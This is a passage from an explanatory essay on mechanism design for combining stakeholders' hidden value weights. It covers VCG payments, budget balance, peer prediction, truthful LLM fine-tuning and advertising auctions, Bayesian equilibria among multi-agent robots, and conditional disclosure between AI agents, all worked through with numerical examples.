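| B | X or Y | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| C | X | 14 | 11 | 3 |

After paying, A keeps 3.5 points, B keeps 5.5 and C keeps 2.5. If A exaggerates its cost weight to get X, the other two get only 7 between them, so A pays 6. X is worth 9 to A, so A keeps 3, half a point less than if it had reported its true weight.

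Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, give the general form of such payments:

$$p_i = h_i(\hat u_{-i}) - \sum_{j \ne i} \hat u_j(x)$$

Here $x$ is the plan the designer picks, $\hat u_j$ is the utility that household $j$ reports, and $h_i$ is any amount that depends only on the other households' reports. In VCG, it is the most that the others could have had without $i$. Subtracting the payment from household $i$'s true utility gives

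$$u_i(x) + \sum_{j \ne i} \hat u_j(x) - h_i(\hat u_{-i})$$

Household $i$ can't change the last term, so it wants the plan that maximises the first two. An honest report makes the designer pick that plan, even if the other households are lying.

The payment rule doesn't work if households lie together. If A and B both report a cost weight of 1, X wins and neither pays anything, because X would still win if either report were removed. A then keeps 9 points instead of 3.5, while B loses only half a point, so A could easily pay B to go along.

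### Where the money goes

The mechanism collects 5 points from the households. As Holmstrom (2016) notes in *Lecture Slides*, VCG doesn't necessarily balance its budget. Setting $h_i$ to zero would replace this surplus with a larger deficit. Each household would then receive the value of Y to the other two, and the designer would have to supply 33 points to implement a plan worth 16.5.

If the designer returned the 5 points in equal shares, C could gain by reporting a cost weight of 0 instead of 0.2. Y would still win, but A's payment would rise from 2 to 4, which would raise C's share from 1.67 to 2.33. A household's rebate must therefore depend only on the others' reports, but this can leave the designer short of money. If A had reported 0, Z would have won and nobody would have paid anything, so the designer would have had no money to pay A a rebate based on B's and C's reports.

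If the designer destroys the money, the households keep 11.5 points in total. Z, the worst of the three plans, would have given them 14 if the designer had imposed it without collecting payments. If the money goes to a charity instead, the households still lose it. If the landlord keeps it, the landlord gains by asking the tenants questions on which they disagree. The problem is usually smaller in large groups, because a household pays only if its report changes the decision, and few reports do.

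### Balancing the budget with shared beliefs

d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, note that mechanisms in which honesty is best whatever others do generally leave the central agency with a budget problem. They then study mechanisms that use people's beliefs about one another. In the expected-externality mechanism, each household receives an award equal to the utility that the others could expect, given its report. The other households share the cost of that award equally:

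$$T_i = e_i(\hat w_i) - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \ne i} e_j(\hat w_j)$$

Here $T_i$ is what household $i$ receives and $e_i(\hat w_i)$ is its award when it reports the weights $\hat w_i$. The designer calculates the award from beliefs about the others' weights, not from their actual reports. The transfers always add up to zero.

Suppose everyone believes that each household's cost weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The awards are then about 12.3 for A, 13.4 for B and 12.7 for C. Each household also pays a share of the others' awards, so on balance A pays about 0.8 points, C pays 0.1 and B receives 0.9. Together, the households keep all 16.5 points that Y is worth to them. If A reports a cost weight of 1 instead of 0.9, it can expect to gain 0.43 from better plans, but its award falls by 0.48.

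This is a weaker guarantee than VCG's. Honesty is best only on average, and only if the others are honest and everyone shares the designer's beliefs. If A learned B's and C's actual weights, it would know that reporting 1 gets it X instead of Y, which would gain it 3.5 points and still lose it only 0.48 from its award. A designer who uses the wrong distribution of weights may also calculate awards that make lying profitable.

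### When people can refuse to take part

A household might also refuse to join once it knows how much it is likely to pay. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 how much this matters for trade. Suppose A owns a space on the roof that is worth 4 points to A and 6 to C, who wants it for solar panels. Under VCG, C pays A's value of 4 and A receives C's value of 6, so somebody else has to supply the other 2 points.

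The shortfall equals the whole gain from the trade. A has a reason to overstate what the space is worth to A, and C has a reason to understate what it is worth to C. VCG removes both reasons by giving each of them the full gain of 2, but the trade produces only 2 in total. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can ensure that every worthwhile trade happens without either requiring a subsidy or leaving one side expecting to lose by taking part. Their theorem assumes that the two values are independent and that neither side can be sure in advance whether trade is worthwhile.

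The loss can be moderate. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best mechanism without a subsidy lets the two trade only when the buyer's value is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's, and it achieves about 84% of the possible gains. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) reports that auctions with many buyers and sellers use private information more efficiently as the number of traders grows. Managers who can impose an energy plan on a building's residents avoid the problem, but two companies deciding whether to share a system can't, because either one can refuse.

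### Decisions that repeat

Some systems make decisions continually, and people's circumstances change between decisions. *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2012) gives the example of a taxi dispatcher who wants the largest total profit. The dispatcher knows what each fare is worth, but only the drivers know where their taxis are, and they may lie about it to get more fares. A household would fit this model if its weights depended in a known way on something private, such as whether anyone at home is ill.

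In each period, the planner asks everyone for their current state, carries out the best joint action, and pays each agent an amount equal to what the others earn. Every agent then receives the system's total earnings, so it wants the same thing as the planner. With $n$ agents, these payments cost $n-1$ times the total. To recover the money, the planner also charges each agent a fixed amount per period, which it calculates at the start from what the others can expect to earn, so the agent's later reports can't change the charge.

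Cavallo and colleagues prove that honesty is then a Markov perfect equilibrium: whatever has happened so far, honesty is an agent's best strategy if the others are honest from then on. The payments cancel out on average, but not in every case. In one of their examples, an agent earns 0.4 and pays a charge of 0.5 each period, because the other agent has an even chance of earning 1 per period or nothing. If the other agent turns out to earn nothing, the first receives no payment to offset its charge and loses 0.1 every period, so it would like to leave.

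The planner can't fix this by recalculating the charge from what happens, because agents could then steer the system towards states that reduce their own charges. It helps if the system regularly returns to a known state, for example every morning, because people can then decide again whether to take part. The best joint plan is also hard to compute, since the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Cavallo and colleagues give a fast method for when only one agent can act at a time. They present proofs but no experiments.

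### Payments for a shared language model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply VCG to organisations that share the cost of fine-tuning one language model, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group privately knows how it scores possible responses and how many members it has. The provider trains the model to maximise

$$\sum_i n_i\, v_i(\theta) - D(\theta)$$

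where $n_i$ is the reported size of group $i$, $v_i(\theta)$ is the average score it gives to the model's responses, and $D(\theta)$ is the usual penalty for moving away from the initial model. Group size acts as a person weight, so a group can gain influence by overstating it. A group can also pretend to dislike its least favourite response more than it does. Sun and colleagues prove that without payments, this second lie benefits any group that gives every response a positive score and doesn't score them all equally.

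Each group pays the amount by which its presence reduces the rest of this objective, including the penalty. Each group then does best by reporting both its scores and its size honestly, whatever the other groups report, and no honest group ends up with negative utility. The household example shows why one payment can prevent lies about both scores and size. A can get X by claiming to be two households, but X still leaves the others 6 points worse off, so A still pays 6.

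For the most common penalties, any other payment rule that makes honesty best differs from Sun and colleagues' rule only by amounts that a group can't influence. If the provider's errors in measuring a group's scores are at most $\epsilon$, the group can gain at most $2 n_i \epsilon$ by misreporting its scores. Sun and colleagues note that their payments don't work for training objectives that aren't sums, such as the Nash product or a version of maximin.

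The main practical difficulty is computation, because the provider has to train another model for each group to find out what would have happened without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest using versions of the model saved during the main training run instead, but this no longer strictly guarantees honesty. The provider could also stop the extra training runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may leave the provider paying some groups.

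They tested the mechanism with Llama-2 7B and two simulated groups. In one task, one group wanted harmless responses and the other wanted funny ones, and in a second task the groups wanted different qualities in summaries. The provider chose from a limited set of blended models. A group could overstate its size or exaggerate how much its preferences differed from the other group's. Both lies got it a model it liked better, but the higher payments outweighed the gain in every case. The theory already predicts this for a fixed set of models, so the more informative finding is that such simple lies would work without payments. The experiment can't show whether real hospitals would understand the payments well enough to trust them.

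*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, by Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), avoids extra training by choosing among finished replies. For example, a user asks how to learn an instrument online, and two companies that sell lessons and instruments want the reply to mention them. Only the advertisers know how much each reply is worth to them. The auction, called MOSAIC, works as follows:

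1. A language model writes several candidate replies.
2. Each advertiser reports how much it values each one.
3. The platform draws one reply at random. A reply is more likely to win if advertisers value it highly and if the platform's ordinary model would have been likely to produce it.
4. Each advertiser pays an amount that depends on how its report changed these probabilities.

VCG would require the best distribution over all replies, which is too hard to compute. With VCG payments and an approximate solution, an advertiser might gain by lying. Soumalias and colleagues instead use payments designed for the random draw itself, so honesty gives an advertiser the highest expected utility even with only a few candidates. Suppose two replies would be equally likely without a certain advertiser, which values one at 1 and the other at 0. With the settings from their experiments, honesty raises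 the chance of its preferred reply to 73%. The advertiser pays 0.11 on average, so its expected utility is 0.62. If it claims to value that reply at 3, the chance rises to 95%, but the average payment rises to 0.50 and its expected utility falls to 0.45.

An advertiser that values all replies equally pays nothing on average, and one that values every reply at zero or more won't lose on average. But an advertiser that gives some replies a negative value may lose whether or not it takes part, because the platform will send a reply either way.

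The experiments used 50 questions with 25 random variations each, and two invented advertisers per question. When the model that wrote the candidates had descriptions of the advertisers, 20 candidates were almost enough to match the estimated quality of the ideal distribution. The experiments measured the advertisers' benefit and the platform's revenue rather than honesty, so the evidence for honesty is the proof. The user doesn't bid, so the user's interests count only through the requirement that replies stay close to the ordinary model's. The platform decides how strict that requirement is, and so in effect sets the user's person weight.

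### Paying with influence

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, use no money at all. In their model, a platform asks workers which of two answers is right, for example whether a road is congested, and uses their reports to fine-tune a language model. Each worker has a private belief, which is a probability between 0 and 1. The truth $y$ comes out later, and the platform then updates the worker's influence. With one question per round, the rule is

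$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i \big(1 - \alpha\,(r_i - y)^2\big)$$

where $r_i$ is the report, $y$ is 0 or 1, and $\alpha$ sets how severe the penalty is.

Scoring reports by squared error encourages honesty. A worker who is 60% sure of congestion expects a squared error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6, 0.28 from reporting 0.8 and 0.40 from reporting 1. A simpler rule could reward exaggeration. Suppose the platform gives full influence for a report within 0.2 of the outcome (1 for congestion, 0 for none), half for one within 0.5, and none otherwise. The same worker would then expect an influence of 0.3 from reporting honestly and 0.6 from reporting 0.8.

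Hao and Duan prove that honesty maximises a worker's expected influence over time. They also prove that the platform's total error exceeds the best single worker's by at most an amount that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average excess per round shrinks towards zero. If the platform learns the wrong answer in a small share $\epsilon$ of cases, a worker's best report differs from the truth by at most $\epsilon$.

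In a simulation with five workers and 500 rounds, the most accurate worker ended up with over 90% of the influence. Hao and Duan then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to tell whether radio channels were in use. Their method did better than five alternatives, including taking the median report. The measure counted questions that the fine-tuned model got right and the original got wrong, but not the reverse, so it could overstate the improvement.

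The proof also assumes that workers want influence or pay for its own sake. A resident who wants less traffic on her street might falsely report congestion to send drivers elsewhere, even if she loses some influence. The method also works only for facts that can be checked later. The platform can check whether a road was congested, but no later event will reveal that household A's cost weight was 0.9.

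### When nobody can check a report

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, uses another person's report in place of the missing truth. Suppose we ask a building's residents whether their new heating system is noisy. They all start out thinking it is equally likely to be noisy or quiet. Each resident has an 80% chance of hearing noise if the system is noisy and a 20% chance if it is quiet. A resident who hears noise should then put the probability that another resident hears it at 68%, and one who hears nothing should put it at 32%.

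The designer turns each resident's report into one of these two forecasts, compares it with another resident's report, and pays one point minus the squared error. If the other resident is honest, someone who heard noise can expect 0.78 points for saying so and 0.65 for denying it. But if residents agreed to report noise whatever they heard, each would get 0.90, more than for honesty, and the designer would learn nothing. The designer also needs to know the probabilities to calculate the forecasts.

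Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the designer to know them. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. An answer $k$ earns

$$\log \frac{\text{actual share who answer } k}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares for } k}$$

and people earn a second score for accurate predictions. An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people expected. If 60% of residents say they care most about cost and the average prediction was 50%, that answer earns about 0.18. The remaining 40%, who say carbon, earn about −0.22 if the average prediction for carbon was also 50%.

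This rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own view as some evidence of what others think. Someone who cares most about cost will usually expect cost to be more popular than other people predict, so they expect an honest answer to score well. The proof requires many respondents who start with the same beliefs and draw the same conclusions from the same views. Three households would be far too few, and people who know they have unusual tastes might not reason this way.

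Both methods also assume that people care only about the reward. But Household A gains 3.5 points if it gets X instead of Y, and a reward for honesty has to outweigh the chance of that gain. The methods are therefore better suited to surveys in which nobody's answer has much effect on the decision.

### The advantage of being rich

VCG treats a euro as worth the same to everyone. Suppose instead that A is rich, so that a point of utility is worth €20 to A but only €10 to B and C. The totals in euros are 250 for X, 220 for Y and 150 for Z. X wins, as it did when the designer counted A twice, because A's greater wealth has in effect given it a person weight of 2. A pays €60, or 3 points, which leaves it with 6 points, while C gets a plan worth 2 points.

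A's €60 would more than cover what B and C lose by getting X instead of Y (€5 and €35), and A would still be €10 better off than with Y for free. But the mechanism doesn't give B and C the money, and promising it to them could again give the households reasons to lie. C might also refuse to treat €35 as compensation, because if C cares about carbon for the sake of strangers, the payment doesn't help those strangers.

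The designer could instead correct for wealth. If tax records show that a euro matters half as much to A, the designer can count A's euros at half their value. Y then wins and A pays €40, which is the same 2 points as before. This is still strategyproof if A can't influence the correction. But if the designer asked households how much money matters to them, they would all have a reason to exaggerate.

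The objection is weaker for the organisations in the two language-model proposals. Hospitals that share a model have to divide the training cost, and advertisers already pay for attention. Soumalias and colleagues limit their claim to settings where it is reasonable to charge. Even so, a well-funded hospital could outbid a poor one that serves more vulnerable patients.

Another reply is to give everyone an equal budget of credits that they can't buy or exchange for money. This fails for a single decision because leftover credits are worthless, so every household with a preference would spend its whole budget. Over many decisions, households have a reason to save credits for what matters most to them, as in the proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca. Under quadratic voting, $v$ votes on one decision cost $v^2$ credits, so 100 credits buy ten votes on one decision or five votes on each of four. The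 rising price discourages people from spending everything on one issue unless they care about it strongly. These schemes aren't strategyproof, since people can save credits by guessing which votes will be close.

Designers can also use penalties other than money, such as a long wait or a demanding form for anyone who asks for extra weight. A rich household can't simply pay to avoid a wait. But nobody receives the time that people lose, so these penalties are wasteful in the same way as destroying the 5 points that VCG collects. They can also favour people with time to spare over a parent with two jobs. Hao and Duan's penalty avoids this waste because the influence that one worker loses passes to the others, but it would need some way to check how much C really cares about carbon.

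## How well can separate agents coordinate without seeing each other's weights?

In the mechanisms described so far, somebody collects the reports and chooses one outcome for the group. Many systems have nobody in that position. For example, delivery robots from two companies may share streets, and each decides for itself where to go. The best choice for one robot depends on what the other will do, which depends on weights the first robot can't see.

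This seems to lead to an endless chain of guesses. Agent 1 needs a belief about agent 2's weights, a belief about what agent 2 believes about agent 1's weights, and so on. Harsanyi cut the chain short in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, I–III Part I* (1967) by putting everything private about a player into a single variable, now called the player's type. Here, an agent's type is its value weights. The model treats the types as drawn by lottery at the start of the game. Everyone knows the odds, which economists call the common prior, but each agent sees only its own type. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* compares this to drawing the players at random from populations in which everybody knows how common each type is.

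A strategy is then a rule that gives an action for every type the agent might have had. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no type of any agent can expect to gain by switching to another action:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(s_i(t_i),\, s_{-i}(t_{-i}),\, t_i) \mid t_i\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(a,\, s_{-i}(t_{-i}),\, t_i) \mid t_i\big] \quad \text{for every type } t_i \text{ and action } a$$

Here $t_i$ is agent $i$'s type, $s_i$ is its strategy, and $-i$ stands for the other agents. The average is over the others' types. An agent doesn't need to see those types, because it can use the others' strategies and the odds of each type to work out how often they will take each action.

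### Two agents and two routes

Suppose two robots each choose between a northern route, which is faster, and a southern route, which uses less energy. Each gains 3 if they choose the same route, because they can then share a charging stop. Each also gains either 1 or 2.5 for taking the route it prefers, whatever the other robot chooses. Each robot is equally likely to prefer either route, the gains of 1 and 2.5 are equally likely, and the two robots' preferences are independent.

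Value weights could produce these numbers. If the northern route scores 5 on speed and 0 on energy, and the southern route scores the reverse, a robot that puts a weight of 0.75 on speed and the rest on energy prefers north by 2.5 points, and one that puts 0.6 on speed prefers it by 1 point. Robots with speed weights of 0.25 and 0.4 prefer south by the same amounts.

If each robot takes the route it prefers, it always gets its bonus, which averages 1.75. The robots match half the time, which adds an average of 1.5, so each robot averages 3.25. This is an equilibrium because the other robot is equally likely to take either route, so a robot can't improve its chance of a match and does best by taking the route it prefers.

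The robots do better with a fixed convention, such as always going north. They always match, and each gets its bonus half the time, for an average of 3.875 points. This is an equilibrium too, since a robot that goes south alone loses 3 points and gains at most 2.5. No other pair of rules based only on each robot's own taste has a higher average.

In a worse equilibrium, both robots go north unless they strongly prefer south, so each goes north 75% of the time. A robot with a weak preference for south expects 2.25 from going north and 1.75 from going south, while one with a strong preference expects 2.25 from north and 3.25 from south, so neither would gain by switching. The average is only 3.375. Each robot can use the common prior to calculate its best reply to a given strategy, but the prior doesn't determine which equilibrium to play.

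### What messages add

If the robots can tell each other which route they prefer, they can both take that route when they agree and toss a coin that both can see when they disagree. They then always take the same route, and each gets its bonus 75% of the time, so the average rises to 4.3125.

Neither robot gains by lying about which route it prefers. If the other robot reports north, a robot that prefers north is sure to get it by telling the truth but has only an even chance if it lies. If the other reports south, telling the truth gives it an even chance and lying gives it none. Once they settle on a route, neither gains by switching alone, because it would lose the 3 points for matching.

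If the robots could also see the strength of each other's tastes, they could let the stronger taste win and toss a coin only when the strengths are equal. The average would be 4.40625. But this doesn't work if the robots have to trust each other's claims. If the other robot is honest, a robot with a weak taste wins 25% of conflicts by being honest and 75% by claiming a strong taste. Every robot would therefore claim a strong taste, a coin would settle every conflict, and the average would fall back to 4.3125. A charge for claiming a strong taste could prevent this, like the payments in the previous section.

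| What the robots do | Average for each robot | Would they go along with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow their own tastes | 3.25 | Yes |
| Always go north | 3.875 | Yes |
| Report tastes and toss a coin over conflicts | 4.3125 | Yes |
| Let the stronger taste win | 4.40625 | Only if they can see or verify strengths |

In this example, the robots gain about 82% of the possible improvement over the fixed convention by learning the direction of each other's tastes. Learning the strengths of those tastes adds less because strength matters only when the robots disagree and one cares more than the other.

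### Does equilibrium require visible weights?

Li and colleagues argue that agents must be able to see or model one another's weights to reach a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. They state three theorems:

1. If each agent knows only that the others' weights are uniformly distributed, so that every set of weights is equally likely, the idea of a Bayesian Nash equilibrium is "inapplicable".
2. If every agent sees the others' weights before it acts, an equilibrium exists.
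3. If each agent's weights are a continuous function of what it privately observes, an equilibrium exists.

The last two also assume that the payoffs are continuous and the sets of possible actions are suitably limited.

Theorem 1 is false, as a small change to the route example shows. In the changed version, each robot's weight on speed, $w$, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither robot knows anything else about the other's weight. The northern route is worth $5w$ and the southern route $5(1-w)$, plus 3 if both robots choose the same route. Suppose the other robot goes north whenever its own weight is above 0.5, and south otherwise. It then takes each route half the time, so a robot expects $1.5 + 5w$ from going north and $1.5 + 5(1-w)$ from going south, and does best by following the same rule. If both robots follow this rule, neither can gain by changing it, so this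 is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

The proof in the paper's appendix correctly starts with each agent holding a uniform belief about the others' weights. The mistake is the next claim, that an agent can't calculate its expected utility because the others' actions depend on weights it doesn't observe. In technical terms, the others' strategies are not measurable with respect to the agent's own information. This means only that the agent can't tell from its own type exactly what the others will do. It doesn't need to know that to calculate an expected value, just as a gambler can calculate the average roll of a die without seeing how it lands. It is enough that each agent's action is a measurable function of that agent's own type, which the same appendix assumes when it defines strategies.

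Theorem 1 also contradicts Theorem 3. Suppose each agent privately observes only its own weights, which are uniformly distributed. Its weights are then a continuous function of its observation, so Theorem 3 implies that an equilibrium exists, while Theorem 1 implies that none does. Even the proof of Theorem 2 has each agent average over what the others privately observe, which is the same kind of calculation that the proof of Theorem 1 rules out.

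Economists had proved long before that such equilibria exist. Milgrom and Weber (1985), in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, proved existence theorems for games in which players have private information, and *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information* strengthened their result for strategies that give each type a lottery over actions. These results require conditions on the payoffs and on how the players' types are related, and independent types are the easiest case. Mathematicians have constructed two-player Bayesian games that have no equilibrium, but hidden weights alone don't cause this.

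Seeing each other's weights can still help agents reach a better outcome, as it does for the robots. It may also make training easier, since the weights help explain why the other agents behave as they do.

### Training together and acting apart

The method that Li and colleagues propose doesn't depend on Theorem 1. It uses centralised training with decentralised execution, which Rădulescu and colleagues describe as a middle ground between fully central and fully separate control. Agents share information while they learn but act on their own afterwards. The method works as follows:

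1. During training, a network encodes each agent's observation, action and value weights as a list of numbers.
2. An attention layer compares these lists and calculates how much each agent should take every other agent into account.
3. A critic, the part of the system that evaluates actions, uses the result to predict each agent's future score on every value.
4. Each agent multiplies these predictions by its own value weights and adjusts its policy to increase the total.
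5. After training, the agents no longer use the critic. Each acts on its own observation and weights, without messages.

This method therefore hides the weights from the other agents only after training. A developer who runs it must see everyone's weights during training, or simulate them well enough to produce useful agents.

Li and colleagues tested the method in nine simulated environments, with ten training runs in each. In "Catch", agents try to keep a safe distance from one another while surrounding a target that moves away when they get close. In "Escort", the target moves along a fixed path. In "Spread", agents try to cover several landmarks without using much energy. The table shows global utility, the average of the agents' own weighted scores.

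| | Catch | Escort | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents use only their own weights | 161.0 | 290.0 | −130.7 |
| Agents see everyone's weights | 255.9 | 569.9 | −128.3 |
| MADDPG, an existing method that combines the scores before learning | 397.8 | 316.0 | −198.0 |
| Attention-based critic | 528.1 | 613.8 | −53.8 |

The attention-based method had the highest average global utility in all nine environments. Agents that saw everyone's weights did better on average than those that used only their own, although in Spread the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. In Catch, the results with visible weights had a standard deviation of 91.4, and MADDPG did better even though its agents didn't see one another's weights.

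These experiments don't test Theorem 1, because in all of them an agent's weights were a linear function of what it observed, which is the situation in Theorem 3. Li and colleagues cite the poor results of agents that used only their own weights as support for Theorem 1. But by Theorem 3, an equilibrium existed for those agents, so the problem was evidently that they failed to learn good policies. After training, the agents with the attention-based critic had the same information and did more than three times as well in Catch, so the gain must have come from how they learned.

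It isn't clear which part of the training helped. The comparison has no version with an attention layer but without the others' weights, so the attention layer might explain most of the gain. The agents that saw everyone's weights used an ordinary critic, and their policies had more inputs to learn from, which could be why they did worse. The experiments show that the method finds good joint behaviour in these environments, but they don't show that it finds an equilibrium, because they didn't test whether any agent could have gained by changing its policy.

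### Agents from different developers

A common prior is a natural assumption when one developer trains all the agents in the same simulation, but it is much harder to justify when two companies train their agents separately and the agents meet only after deployment.

The companies may prepare for different equilibria. Suppose one company's robots have learned to go north every time and the other's to go south. Each rule works perfectly among robots from the same company. When robots from the two companies meet, they never match, and each averages only 0.875. They would have done much better if each had ignored the other and followed its own tastes. Neither company would have found the problem by testing its robots on their own, because it only appears when the two companies' robots meet.

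The companies' agents may also form different beliefs about private information. Suppose households A and C each send an agent to agree on an energy plan, and they get nothing if the talks fail. A's agent demands plan X and says it has committed to walking away otherwise, but C's agent doesn't know whether A's agent can make such a commitment. Plan X is worth 2 to C. If C insists on plan Y instead, it gets 5.5 if A is bluffing and nothing if A isn't. C should therefore accept X if it thinks there is more than a 64% chance that A's agent can commit.

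If both agents put that chance at 70%, C gives way and they agree on X. If both put it at 50%, A expects a refusal, so it doesn't commit itself and they settle on Y. But suppose C puts the chance at 50% while A thinks C puts it at 70%. If A can commit itself to its threat, it does, because it wrongly expects C to give way. C refuses, and both get nothing.

The developers could avoid this by agreeing in advance how their agents will form such estimates, for example by fitting one statistical model to records that both can see. Averaging the agents' own reported estimates wouldn't be enough, because C's agent would report a low number to discourage the threat.

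*Games with Incomplete Information Played by `Bayesian' Players, Part III* calls a game consistent if a single probability distribution could have produced all the players' beliefs. It argues for treating games as consistent unless there is a special reason not to. The usual defence is that people with the same information should have the same beliefs, so any difference must come from private information. One could extend this to AI systems by treating each agent's training data as part of its private information. But the agents would then need a common prior over the data that other companies might have used, and it is hard to see where they would get one.

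### Agents that disagree about fairness

Agents can fail to coordinate even when they know each other's payoffs exactly. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study agents trained to follow different ideas of fairness. In one game, two agents each choose B or S, and both get nothing unless their choices match.

| | Both choose B | Both choose S | A fair coin decides |
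|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 gets | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Agent 2 gets | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Lowest payoff | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Product | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

The utilitarian sum favours B, maximin favours S, and the Nash product favours the coin. All three rules treat the agents impartially, but if one company trains its agent to maximise the sum and the other trains its agent to follow maximin, both agents get nothing.

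Agents can end up with incompatible rules even if nobody chooses the rules for them. Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents with LOLA, a method in which each agent considers how its behaviour affects the other's learning. Different training runs settled on different outcomes, so agents from separate runs often failed to cooperate when paired. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate, they cooperated without difficulty.

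A more complicated game shows how disagreement can lead to punishment. Two agents move around a grid and collect coins. They can take some coins only by working together, and these are worth more to one agent than the other. Each agent can take other coins alone. To maximise the sum, they should always take the shared coins. A rule that penalises inequality lets the agent that benefits less take some coins for itself. The agents use a form of tit-for-tat in which each cooperates according to its own welfare function and punishes the other for departing from it.

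The table shows how well different pairs of agents did. A score of 1 is the best possible result according to at least one of the two welfare functions, and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate. A flexible agent accepts either function. If it detects that its partner is using a different one, it picks again at random instead of punishing the partner.

| Player 1's rule | Player 2 maximises the sum | Player 2 penalises inequality | Player 2 is flexible |
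|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Penalises inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Flexible | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The mismatch was very harmful in one direction (0.12) and almost harmless in the other (0.92). A likely explanation is that the agents come into conflict only when the one that penalises inequality also gets less from the shared coins. It takes coins for itself, which is fair under its own weights, and the other agent punishes it for cheating. When the roles are reversed, the agent that gets less still maximises the sum, so the other has nothing to punish.

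Making one of the agents flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was. But flexible agents are easy to exploit. The best reply to an agent that will never change its rule is to adopt that rule, so a developer can get its preferred outcome by building a stubborn agent. In the game with B and S, suppose two flexible agents settle on each outcome half the time. If agent 1's developer thinks that agent 2 is flexible with probability $f$, a flexible agent can expect $3f + 2(1-f)$ and one that insists on B can expect $4f$. Insisting on B is therefore better if $f$ is above 2/3. The same threshold applies to agent 2's developer, so if both developers' estimates are above 2/3, both will build stubborn agents and get nothing.

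Stastny and colleagues assume that each agent knows the other's payoffs, and acknowledge that this may be unrealistic. Hidden weights would make coordination harder. If agent 2 refuses to choose B and agent 1 can't see its payoffs, agent 1 can't tell whether agent 2 has a different idea of fairness, gets nothing from B, or is holding out for a better deal.

### Disclosure with conditions

If the robots could prove how strong their tastes are, they could follow the stronger taste without having to trust each other. A robot with a strong taste would prove it, so the other could assume that a robot without proof had a weak taste. But proof sometimes reveals information that the other side can exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example about two countries on the verge of war. One country could avoid a war by letting inspectors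 confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover where its defences are weak, and the other country would then attack there. The strong country therefore refuses the inspection, and the countries fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to let agents make disclosure conditional on what the other side has committed itself to do. It works as follows:

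1. Each agent submits a device, which is a rule that can depend on the other agents' devices.
2. An agent's device reveals its type to another agent only if that agent has submitted the expected device. The type it reveals must be the true one.
3. If all the devices are as expected, the agents carry out the outcome they planned for those types.
4. If one agent submits a different device, the others hide their types from it and act to keep its payoff as low as they can.

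The strong country can then open its bases on condition that the other has committed not to attack the weak spot. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome in which every type of every agent expects at least as much as it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. This includes efficient outcomes that agents couldn't reach by relying on honest reports. In trade, for example, these devices get around the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved, because a buyer who must reveal the true value can't understate it.

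In the route example, if the robots follow the stronger taste, a robot with a weak taste has an expected value of 3.625 and one with a strong taste has 5.1875. If a robot refuses to take part, the other can choose its own route at random, which limits the first robot to an expected value of at most 2.5 if its taste is weak or 4 if it is strong. Both types therefore prefer to disclose their tastes, and the robots reach the average of 4.40625.

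A device that recognises only exact copies of the expected devices would be fragile, since two companies are unlikely to write identical code. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe programs that run one another to see what they would do. Two such programs could go on simulating each other forever, so each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability $\epsilon$, which guarantees that the process ends. This makes the programs slightly exploitable. The most that anyone can gain by submitting a different program is

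$$\delta = \bar{u}\left(\frac{1}{(1-\epsilon)^2} - 1\right)$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the highest payoff anyone could get in the game. For the robots, $\bar{u}$ is 5.5, so with $\epsilon = 0.01$ a robot could gain at most about 0.11.

These results assume a common prior. The agents must also aim for the same outcome, so they can still fail if they disagree about fairness. In 2023, DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged that neither AI systems nor human institutions were transparent enough to make such commitments. An agent would have to prove that it really runs the code it shows, and the code might reveal the agent's private information before the other side had disclosed anything. They suggest placing copies of the agents in a secure box, where the copies could read each other's code but report only what the devices allow. A trusted mediator could do a similar job, but they aim to show what agents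 can achieve without one.

Value weights are especially hard to verify. A neural network may not store them in a form that another agent can read. Even if it does, reading them shows only which weights the agent uses, and these may differ from what its stakeholder cares about. For example, if household A expects C's agent to inspect A's agent, A can set its agent's cost weight to 1 instead of 0.9 beforehand.

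## What happens when AI agents speak for the stakeholders?

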